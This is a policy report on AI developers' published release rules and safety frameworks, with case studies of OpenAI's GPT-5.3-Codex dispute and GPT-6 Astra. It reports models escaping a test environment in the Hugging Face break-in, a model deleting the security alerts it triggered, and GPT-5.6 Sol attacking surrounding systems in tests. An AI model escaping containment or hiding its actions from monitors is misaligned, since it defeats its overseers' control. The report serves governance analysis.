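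Under Anthropic's policy, the biology result probably crosses the first threshold, so an outsider could expect classifiers and access controls. The recommended standard is that safeguards be difficult to get around "reliably, sustainably", and people could disagree about whether the safeguards met it, given that the 30-hour jailbreak was a single gap that the developer quickly closed. The policy has no cybersecurity threshold, although Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers cyberattacks. If the model were significantly more capable than those Anthropic had already publicly analysed, the company would also have to publish an analysis of its risks. Outsiders could then examine the reasons for the company's decision, even though they could not have predicted it.

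### How twelve frameworks scored

Working at SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tested twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each framework received one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The researchers marked down discretionary wording, so "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

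Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A developer could have scored 51% by adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion.

Risk analysis was the weakest area by that measure. It covers how much risk a developer will accept and how it turns that into thresholds, and even the best commitments combined would have earned only 28%. Median scores were about as low for identifying risks, at 16%, but there the best commitments would have earned 47%. The study found that:

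- no developer stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity
- eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds
- no developer scored above 10% for numerical limits on how often deployment safeguards may fail
- the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%

The third finding is hard to reconcile with xAI's August 2025 framework, which already included the limit of 1 in 20. Stelling and colleagues may have counted that limit as a measure of risk rather than of safeguards. Even with numbers in its framework, xAI scored only 16% overall and 5% for risk treatment, where it had published little detail about its protections.

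The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, also found that risk thresholds are often implicit. A developer that never states how much risk it accepts still shows some tolerance through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders find it hard to dispute that level of risk or notice when the developer raises it.

These scores measure what companies publish, not what they do, so a company could score well with detailed promises it ignores, or badly despite careful private practices. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good, so a developer could earn credit for a clear threshold that was far too high. Their scoring involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Some of the results are also out of date. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it has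 since replaced, and xAI has removed the numbers from its framework.

Assessments that look beyond the frameworks can produce different rankings. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, but the website AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The rankings differ less at the top. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again had the highest overall grade. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade.

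### Why a precise number can be a poor criterion

An exact limit can still be far too loose. Suppose a user rephrases a forbidden question 20 times, and each attempt has an independent 1-in-20 chance of getting an answer. The chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and xAI's limit applied to a set of questions, not to repeated attempts at one, but a low average rate may still offer little protection against a persistent user. The honesty limit was even looser, because a model that was dishonest in 49% of MASK cases would have passed.

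A numerical criterion can also measure the wrong thing. xAI used the MASK test in its rule on loss of control, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model could be honest under pressure in conversation and still cause serious harm when it acts on its own, so a low dishonesty rate is weak evidence that a model will stay under control.

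Developers can still make exceptions to a numerical limit. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, it wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The LessWrong version of the critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out that the rule made no exception for a model's intended use and that xAI had not reported whether the model met the 1-in-20 limit. A developer that knows the limit may also be tempted to test selectively.

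Some numerical criteria are hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the danger threshold. The company reported in October 2024, on its page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques, and it replaced the number with a more general requirement.

Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research has a similar problem. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they amount to a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean making two years of such progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic would still have to judge what the rate would have been without AI and how much of the change AI caused. It revised this definition in April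 and again in July 2026, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Thresholds stated in words can be just as hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but said that reaching this conclusion required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risks so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

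OpenAI has since proposed common capability limits for all developers, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report. The limits would be based on perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values are difficult to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without its perplexity changing. OpenAI published values for its own models but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

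A better numerical limit would have to measure something closely tied to the harm and come with a description of the test. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a limit on successful jailbreaks of less than 1%. Such a limit would mean little unless the developer also specified who attempts the jailbreaks, how long they have, what tools they may use and what counts as success. The developer would also have to commit to holding back any model that failed.

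## What is publication meant to achieve, and has it worked?

People who want developers to publish their release criteria, rather than keep them private, expect four benefits. Outsiders could compare what a developer does with what it promised. A developer would find a public promise harder to abandon when competitors are gaining on it. Other developers and legislators could copy good rules. Customers and governments could plan around the criteria.

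The evidence is strongest that publishing criteria leads others to copy them. Outsiders have used published rules to allege breaches but have struggled to prove them. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is the most detailed test of whether a developer keeps its promises under pressure, and it can be interpreted in two quite different ways.

Release criteria can change what a company does even when they are private. If a developer delays a launch because of its criteria, the delay is evidence in favour of publication only if the developer would have waited less had the criteria been private.

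### Can outsiders check a developer's conduct?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, written within a year of the first safety frameworks, argued that such frameworks help hold companies to their public commitments, and would do so more effectively if companies defined their thresholds more precisely, tested better and reported more openly. It added that this effect could fail because safeguards cost money, which gives a company a reason to interpret a loosely worded threshold in its own favour.

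Good evidence for this argument would be cases where an outsider used a published rule to find a breach that the developer then corrected or an authority confirmed. A count of promises kept and broken across many launches would be even better, because complaints tend to focus on the best-known companies.

Outsiders can easily check some promises, such as whether a company has published the framework it promised. They can also compare a model's launch date with the date of its system card. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model. But a missing card does not always break a promise, because OpenAI promised results only for "major deployments" and can decide that a launch was not major.

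A card can also change after launch. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Later in September, it corrected scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. The log shows these changes, but customers who read the card in the first six days did not have the fuller warning.

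Promises about what happens inside a company are much harder to check, as a dispute in February 2026 showed.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, covers a programming model, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution because the model had passed the warning thresholds on all three hacking tests.

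Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. It argued that the alleged breach also violated California's SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

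OpenAI denied both claims. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

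The published text fits the Midas Project's reading better. OpenAI's table of thresholds has one column for risks and another for safeguards. The phrase about autonomy appears in the risk column, in a passage on how a model that could get past OpenAI's controls might undermine the company's other protections. The safeguards column lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition attached.

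OpenAI's reading has some support, since the passage in the risk column explains why the company wanted that protection. Elsewhere, the framework also lets OpenAI argue that a model will not cause severe harm by itself because it lacks autonomous ability, but as a way to show that safeguards are sufficient. On that reading, OpenAI still had to make the argument and could not treat the requirement as inapplicable.

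The test results leave unclear how autonomous the model was. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, against eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key in a log, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and then reached its target. But when the security firm Irregular tested the model on multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, it solved none of them. A model can improve a good deal and still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind, and the framework does not give a test score for that level.

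The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the rule unclear. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

Publication partly worked here. Within five days of the system card's release, outsiders found the relevant clause and got OpenAI to state publicly how it interpreted the rule. But they could not establish whether OpenAI had broken the rule, because the company had written it and held most of the evidence. ARI, a policy organisation, had already warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

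A similar complaint might now be harder to bring under the law. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, but OpenAI has since put its legal commitments in a separate compliance document.

### Does a public promise resist commercial pressure?

A company that breaks a public promise risks its reputation. Employees who want more time for testing can point to the promise, and executives can use it to explain a delay to investors. The Federation of American Scientists called such commitments "costly signals", citing Anthropic's early pledge to pause scaling or delay a launch if its safety work fell behind.

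A promise supports this argument only if the developer accepts some disadvantage to keep it, such as a later launch or a product with fewer features, and doesn't withdraw it when that disadvantage becomes large. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to follow its full recommendations regardless of what its competitors did, which counts against the argument.

Some evidence from 2025 is favourable. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. Safety frameworks call for this kind of precaution, and all three companies had published one. But the report relied on the companies' own accounts, and a company that feared lawsuits or a scandal might have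 taken the same steps without a framework.

The Astra case offers more to work with, because OpenAI announced its main decisions within weeks of making them.

### GPT-6 Astra, from July to September 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, allowed the company to develop a model further only if its risk with safeguards in place was "high" or lower, and to deploy it only if that risk was "medium" or lower. Version 2, which applied in 2026, instead requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The published text left that standard to be defined later.

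The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. They escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

Several outside experts thought the break-in showed that OpenAI had already reached its own Critical threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who both read the definition of Critical as covering the unreleased model. Johnston also saw room for dispute, because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models met the Critical standard.

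On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company introduced stricter security for Astra and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI also said that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It did not give a separate assessment of the unreleased model that took part in that break-in.

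OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described the wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. OpenAI expected staff to pause any activity that the system flagged as a likely violation of a critical security boundary if they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

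Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The Next Web reported that the escaped model was among those not monitored. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The same post announced that OpenAI would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

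OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, so it could release the model.

OpenAI published some of its evidence. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on further layers, such as classifiers, to stop those. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of cases when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. The post does not give a refusal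 rate that would have been too low for release.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". The release was only partly restricted, mainly for advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI had said it would open first to a small group of testers and later to more people working on defence.

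### Did the rule constrain OpenAI?

The breach and the finding that Astra might be Critical put pressure on OpenAI in the same weeks. The Critical rule applied directly only to the finding. The table groups OpenAI's main measures by the reason the company gave for each.

| Measure | When | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the breach | The breach |
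| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release | Announced 18 August | The breach and the early evidence on Astra |
| Hold the largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The breach and the early evidence on Astra |
| Pause Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | From 7 August | The Critical finding |
| Monitor all use of Astra with tools, including outside training and tests | From 7 August | The Critical finding |
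| Limit advanced cyber functions to testers at first | Announced 1 September | Astra's cyber capabilities |

The fourth and fifth measures are the best evidence that the rule mattered. OpenAI already required monitoring for training and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. The breach alone does not explain the extension. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account of its reasons, and the company had an interest in showing that its framework worked.

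The case is weaker if the rule is read literally, because it requires OpenAI to halt further development and OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. OpenAI could argue that on 7 August it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, only that it could not rule this out. It could also point out that the halt lasts only until it has *specified* adequate safeguards, and that it listed new controls that same day. But the announcement does not describe those controls as the Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether OpenAI considered a full halt necessary, or when the condition for ending one was met.

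Although the rule had begun to constrain OpenAI, the company did not replace the published text before the release. It assessed Astra under version 2, so the announced rewrite did not loosen the wording that applied to the model.

In August, OpenAI filled in a part of the rule that it had left blank. It had expected to publish an update before any model reached Critical, but the update had not appeared. On 1 September, it explained publicly that safeguards at this level had to stop malicious users from developing new attacks on well-defended systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The same post declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. OpenAI was therefore working out what the rule required while it prepared the product that had to satisfy it.

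An earlier commentary on version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, identified this weakness. It found the required level of assurance very unclear even for the High safeguards, which OpenAI had described in some detail. The public had less information about the Critical safeguards.

The rule probably slowed the work on Astra and added to its safeguards. But it did not determine in advance what would be enough, and commercial pressure was likely to matter most on that question.

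### Have others copied the published rules?

The best evidence for this argument is a later document that borrows an identifiable feature from an earlier one, especially if its authors acknowledge the borrowing. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, but growth alone cannot show that publication caused it, because many of the companies had promised at the Seoul summit to write one.

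OpenAI has acknowledged borrowing directly from other companies' policies. In the notes to version 2, it wrote that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel a feature of Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. It could hardly have done this if Anthropic and Meta had kept those documents private. The borrowing affected OpenAI's release process as well as its wording, because the two reports are central to that process.

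Ideas about what a policy should contain also spread through outside experts. The organisation now called METR helped Anthropic write the first policy, then published an outline for others. The Federation of American Scientists found OpenAI's first framework similar in structure to that outline. METR's advice might also have spread privately, but the published outline gave every developer the same starting point.

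xAI refers to risk tiers that it never sets out, which suggests that companies can also copy badly. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave most frameworks also suggest that more companies have adopted the format than follow good practice.

Published rules can also lower standards. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, then announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions should slow any cycle of developers lowering safeguards in response to each other, and the announcement would at least let outsiders see such a cycle begin.

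Legislators in the three American states with frontier AI laws have also copied the format, making it a legal duty to write a framework. The Federation of American Scientists had worried that voluntary frameworks would make government action seem less urgent, but the opposite happened in these states. Johnston still called California's requirements a low floor, because each company chooses its own plan.

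### Can users and governments plan?

Customers could use published criteria to judge whether a model is likely to arrive late, with limits, or only for approved users. Governments could use them to prepare for a dangerous capability before the public gets access to it. Evidence for this argument would be cases where a published rule helped someone make a decision earlier or better, such as a hospital patching its systems before a new hacking model became available.

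OpenAI's announcements did give people some notice. On 7 August, almost four weeks before the release, the security community learned that a model with possible Critical cyber abilities was coming. OpenAI had given a similar warning in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology. In both cases the framework defined the danger, so readers could understand the warning without knowing the test results.

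Customers got less time, since OpenAI warned only two days before the launch that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that users of ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex might have to review a flagged action, while tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. A business that had built an automated service on that interface would have wanted to know this much sooner, but it could not have learned it from the framework, because OpenAI chooses the safeguards for each launch.

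The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined Astra before its release. It reported that limited testing time had made its analysis less thorough and that it could not complete some of the tests it wanted to run. The published rule did not guarantee the institute a minimum testing period.

A forecast would help longer-term planning more than a rule would, but the forecasts that the EU's Code of Practice requires go to the regulator. Readers of the framework in 2025 knew what a Critical model would be able to do but had no official estimate of when one would arrive.

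### Would developers have acted differently without publication?

Companies that publish detailed criteria tend to have more money, larger safety teams and more capable models than those that do not. Each of these could lead to stronger safeguards without any published rule. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore overstate the effect of publication.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Counting alleged breaches would make the more open companies look less trustworthy, because outsiders can accuse a company of breaking a rule only if they know the rule. OpenAI faced the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint because it had published a clause specific enough to argue about. A developer with a vague framework, or none, would have given the Midas Project nothing to cite.

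The Astra case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of publication from other pressures, even within one company. OpenAI was also dealing with the consequences of a break-in at another company. On 4 August, three days before the Astra announcement, a letter from state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. So OpenAI had strong reasons to tighten security whatever its framework required.

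Publication may still have added some pressure. In July, outside experts cited the Critical clause and asked whether OpenAI would halt development. Two weeks later, OpenAI publicly addressed the same threshold, though for another model, and attributed its decision to new test results. This timing is consistent with outside pressure, but also with OpenAI following its internal process. Distinguishing the two would require internal records from before the experts spoke that show what OpenAI's staff planned to do.

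Comparing a company's conduct before and after it published a rule would give better evidence than comparing it with its rivals. A researcher could look at how long the company tested its models, how often it delayed a launch and what safeguards it added. Companies that publish only because a law forces them to would be especially useful to study, since they did not choose openness for reasons of their own. The study would still have to account for models becoming more dangerous, which gives every developer more reason for caution over time. It would also need access to decisions that companies rarely disclose, though the auditors Illinois requires may see some of that material from 2028.

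## What records and staff training does a published rule need?

A published release rule affects a launch only if staff know it, interpret it the same way and record how they applied it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to keeping detailed written records of their risk decisions. Neither company makes a similar commitment in its published policy to train staff in the release rule, and the training they describe is mostly about security.

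### How a rule can fail inside a company

An engineer who has never read the rule may connect a model to a new tool after testing has ended, unaware that the change requires another assessment. Two teams that know the rule can still disagree about what it means. OpenAI conceded in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute that its wording was ambiguous, and staff can misread an ambiguous clause as easily as outsiders can. If nobody records the decision, an auditor cannot later tell whether staff followed the rule, misread it or ignored it.

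On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it disclosed in October 2024:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tests of autonomous ability named in the policy without updating the policy itself, which one reading of an ambiguous clause required.
- It left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, such as prompting a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
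- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the policy's sixfold safety buffer.

The delay was clear from the dates alone. The missing techniques were harder to spot, but staff had listed them in an internal Capability Report, so a reviewer could find the gap without rerunning the tests. The gap could matter a great deal, because a file that records only the success rate for single attempts can look far more reassuring than it should. If a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

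Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, though it was reviewing its own conduct. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. The reason is sensible, but the company can now test almost three months later than before without breaking the rule. Readers therefore need the change log beside the compliance record to see whether a company ended a lapse by following the rule or by relaxing it.

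### The file for one release decision

The earlier comparison of frameworks used an invented model whose biology safeguards held for 30 hours before testers found a way past them. If its developer decides to release it to the public, someone who took no part in that decision should be able to reconstruct it from the records.

The file starts with the exact version of the model and its planned use. Staff may keep training a model after the first tests, so they have to record which version they tested, which version customers will get, and which safeguards were on. The planned use matters because a test in a chat window is weak evidence of how the same model will behave with access to a customer's email.

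The records also need to include the threat models, which are the specific ways the model could cause severe harm. For example, a novice might use it to make a known pathogen, or a thief might copy its weights. Anthropic also commits to documenting its criteria for choosing threat models, which helps a reader notice a danger that nobody considered.

Staff then write and date the test plan and the pass levels before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a team could see the model succeed in six of ten break-in attempts and then decide that only eight would have mattered. OpenAI sets such levels in advance for its automated tests. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024, arguing that they can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. A dated plan can still work if staff may amend it and must record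 when and why they did.

The results should include the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the time testers spent, since a score means little without them. For the safeguards, staff would record who found the 30-hour jailbreak, what they knew beforehand, what they got from the model, and whether anyone attacked the repaired version.

The file should record any dissent before the approval, preferably in the dissenters' own words. For example, one tester may find 30 hours reassuring while another expects a determined group to spend 300. At Anthropic, internal feedback goes with the risk report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The February 2026 version of the policy assigned this feedback to "separate internal reviewers". The July version requires only that the company solicit it, so it no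 longer guarantees that the reviewers are separate from the drafters.

The developer must then explain why the residual risk is acceptable. OpenAI commits to documenting this justification, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For the invented model, the developer might write that its argument fails if someone gets past the biology safeguards in under ten hours, or if customers become able to fine-tune the model. The file should name who will watch for each condition, or the list will have little effect.

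The people who approve the release sign and date the file. They should identify the documents they read and the version of the release rule in force at the time. Staff add later incidents, new test results and changes to the safeguards without overwriting the original reasons for approval.

The table compares this file with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and the EU Code of Practice.

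| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and scope | Models released externally; some internal use | All public models and some internal ones, as of a stated date | Description of the model and its versions |
| Threat models | Risk scenarios | Threat models and the criteria for choosing them | Risk scenarios |
| Pass levels set beforehand | Yes, for automated tests | No | Risk tiers and acceptance criteria in the framework |
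| Results and elicitation | Results; treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound | Results for each model | Results and methods |
| Safeguards | Measures and results | Measures and their effectiveness | Measures taken |
| Dissent | No explicit duty to record it | Internal feedback goes to executives, board and Trust | No explicit duty to record it |
| Reasons for accepting risk | Written justification | Assessment of risks against benefits | Written justification with safety margins |
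| When the reasons lapse | Foreseeable conditions | Plans for further monitoring, but no list of conditions | Foreseeable conditions |
| Sign-off | Refers to the Preparedness Framework | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Account of how the signatory made the decision |
| Later updates | Check every six months, or after a material change | New report every three to six months | Update at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

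Anthropic writes its risk reports on a schedule rather than for each launch, so its record of a single release may be spread over several documents. Each report must cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one.

OpenAI's six-monthly check doesn't always lead to a new model report. The company will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. Its framework has no provision for repeating the check if a planned release is cancelled, as GPT-6.1 Astra's was in September. A serious incident or a material change in capabilities could still trigger an update.

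### Keeping track of the rule itself

A decision file is hard to judge without the version of the rule that applied on the day of the decision. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It commits to publishing each new version no later than the day it takes effect and to recording the changes in a change log. OpenAI allows itself 30 days after a material update to its governance framework to publish the changes and the reasons for them, as California law permits.

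Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies of many updates, which help readers find changes that a short summary might miss. In February, for instance, it promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff with regular security clearance. By July, it promised unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and minimally redacted copies to everyone else with that clearance. Fewer employees may now be able to compare the full reports with what they see at work.

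### How a safety case differs from a checklist

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Staff writing one have to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, rather than just confirm on a checklist that they have completed each required step. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for decisions about developing and deploying AI.

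An assessment now under way at OpenAI illustrates the difference. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz lists the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
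- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These four items depend on one another in an argument, though a checklist would list them separately. For example, if monitors cannot detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence that no subversion occurred.

The argument also needs a defined scope. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first decide what counts as part of the system and which operating conditions the argument covers. They usually focus on harm from intended use. But frontier release rules deal largely with deliberate misuse, and customers can connect a model to tools its developer has never seen, so the system and its operating conditions are hard to define.

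Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects that companies under pressure to continue will end up with unprincipled judgements and a "stamp of approval". A checklist would not solve that problem, but it is easier to audit than a safety case. A developer could sensibly use a checklist to confirm that the tests, dates and signatures exist, and a safety case to argue that the tests justify release.

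### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 describe what a safety case should contain for a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because models' new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

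OpenAI's technical guidelines call for people and AI agents to review training data, and for limits that block progress if models too often recognise that they are being tested. They also recommend keeping transcripts of agents' activity in write-once storage, so that neither an agent nor a careless employee can alter them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. They therefore add to the release file without replacing it.

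The operational guidelines would give individual leaders more power over training than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives its safety advisers over release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

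Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, adds that the guidelines call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a run has failed and explain how. He would also give a veto to the board and to technical staff, to avoid concentrating that power at one level of management. And he wants OpenAI to count an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise the record could include only successful breaches and omit the blocked attempts that showed containment was under strain.

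By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

### Who has to learn what

Staff need different training because they can break the rule in different ways:

- Evaluators need to know the pass levels, the amount of elicitation the rule calls for, and how to record a departure from the test plan.
- Product and sales staff need to recognise changes that reopen a decision, such as a new tool or a new group of customers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, so sales staff have to know which contracts to send.
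- Security staff need to know when to stop a model, whom to call and who may restart it.
- Executives need to understand what the tests cannot establish, because they accept the residual risk.
- Board members need to know which decisions require their approval and which records they can demand.

Security staff need to read the rule and practice applying it. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command, IT之家 reports. If the August targets still apply, staff could take an hour to decide to give that command, so practice drills would probably save more time than a faster switch.

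Staff also need retraining when the rule changes. An Anthropic employee who learned the policy in late February 2026 would have been four versions behind by 8 July.

### What the companies and the EU require on training

OpenAI's governance framework mentions regular training for employees and contractors only as a protection against insider threats, and it refers to promoting "security awareness". Anthropic's security plans from October 2024 also included educating employees about insider risk. Such training can teach an engineer to protect model weights or report a suspicious request for access, but not to recognize when a new feature requires another safety assessment.

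Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's governance commitments require staff to be trained on the release rule itself. Anthropic comes closer, because it shares its risk reports widely and sends its safety roadmap to all full-time employees. But an employee can receive a long report without learning what to do differently. Either company may run such training without disclosing it.

California's law does not list staff training among the ten subjects a framework must cover. Signatories to the EU Code are expected to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's suggested signs of one include an anonymous survey showing that staff understand the framework and know how to raise concerns, and telling staff about whistleblower protections every year. Both help measure whether training has worked, but the Code does not require a course on the release rule or specify who should take one.

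### Reporting a breach and checking compliance

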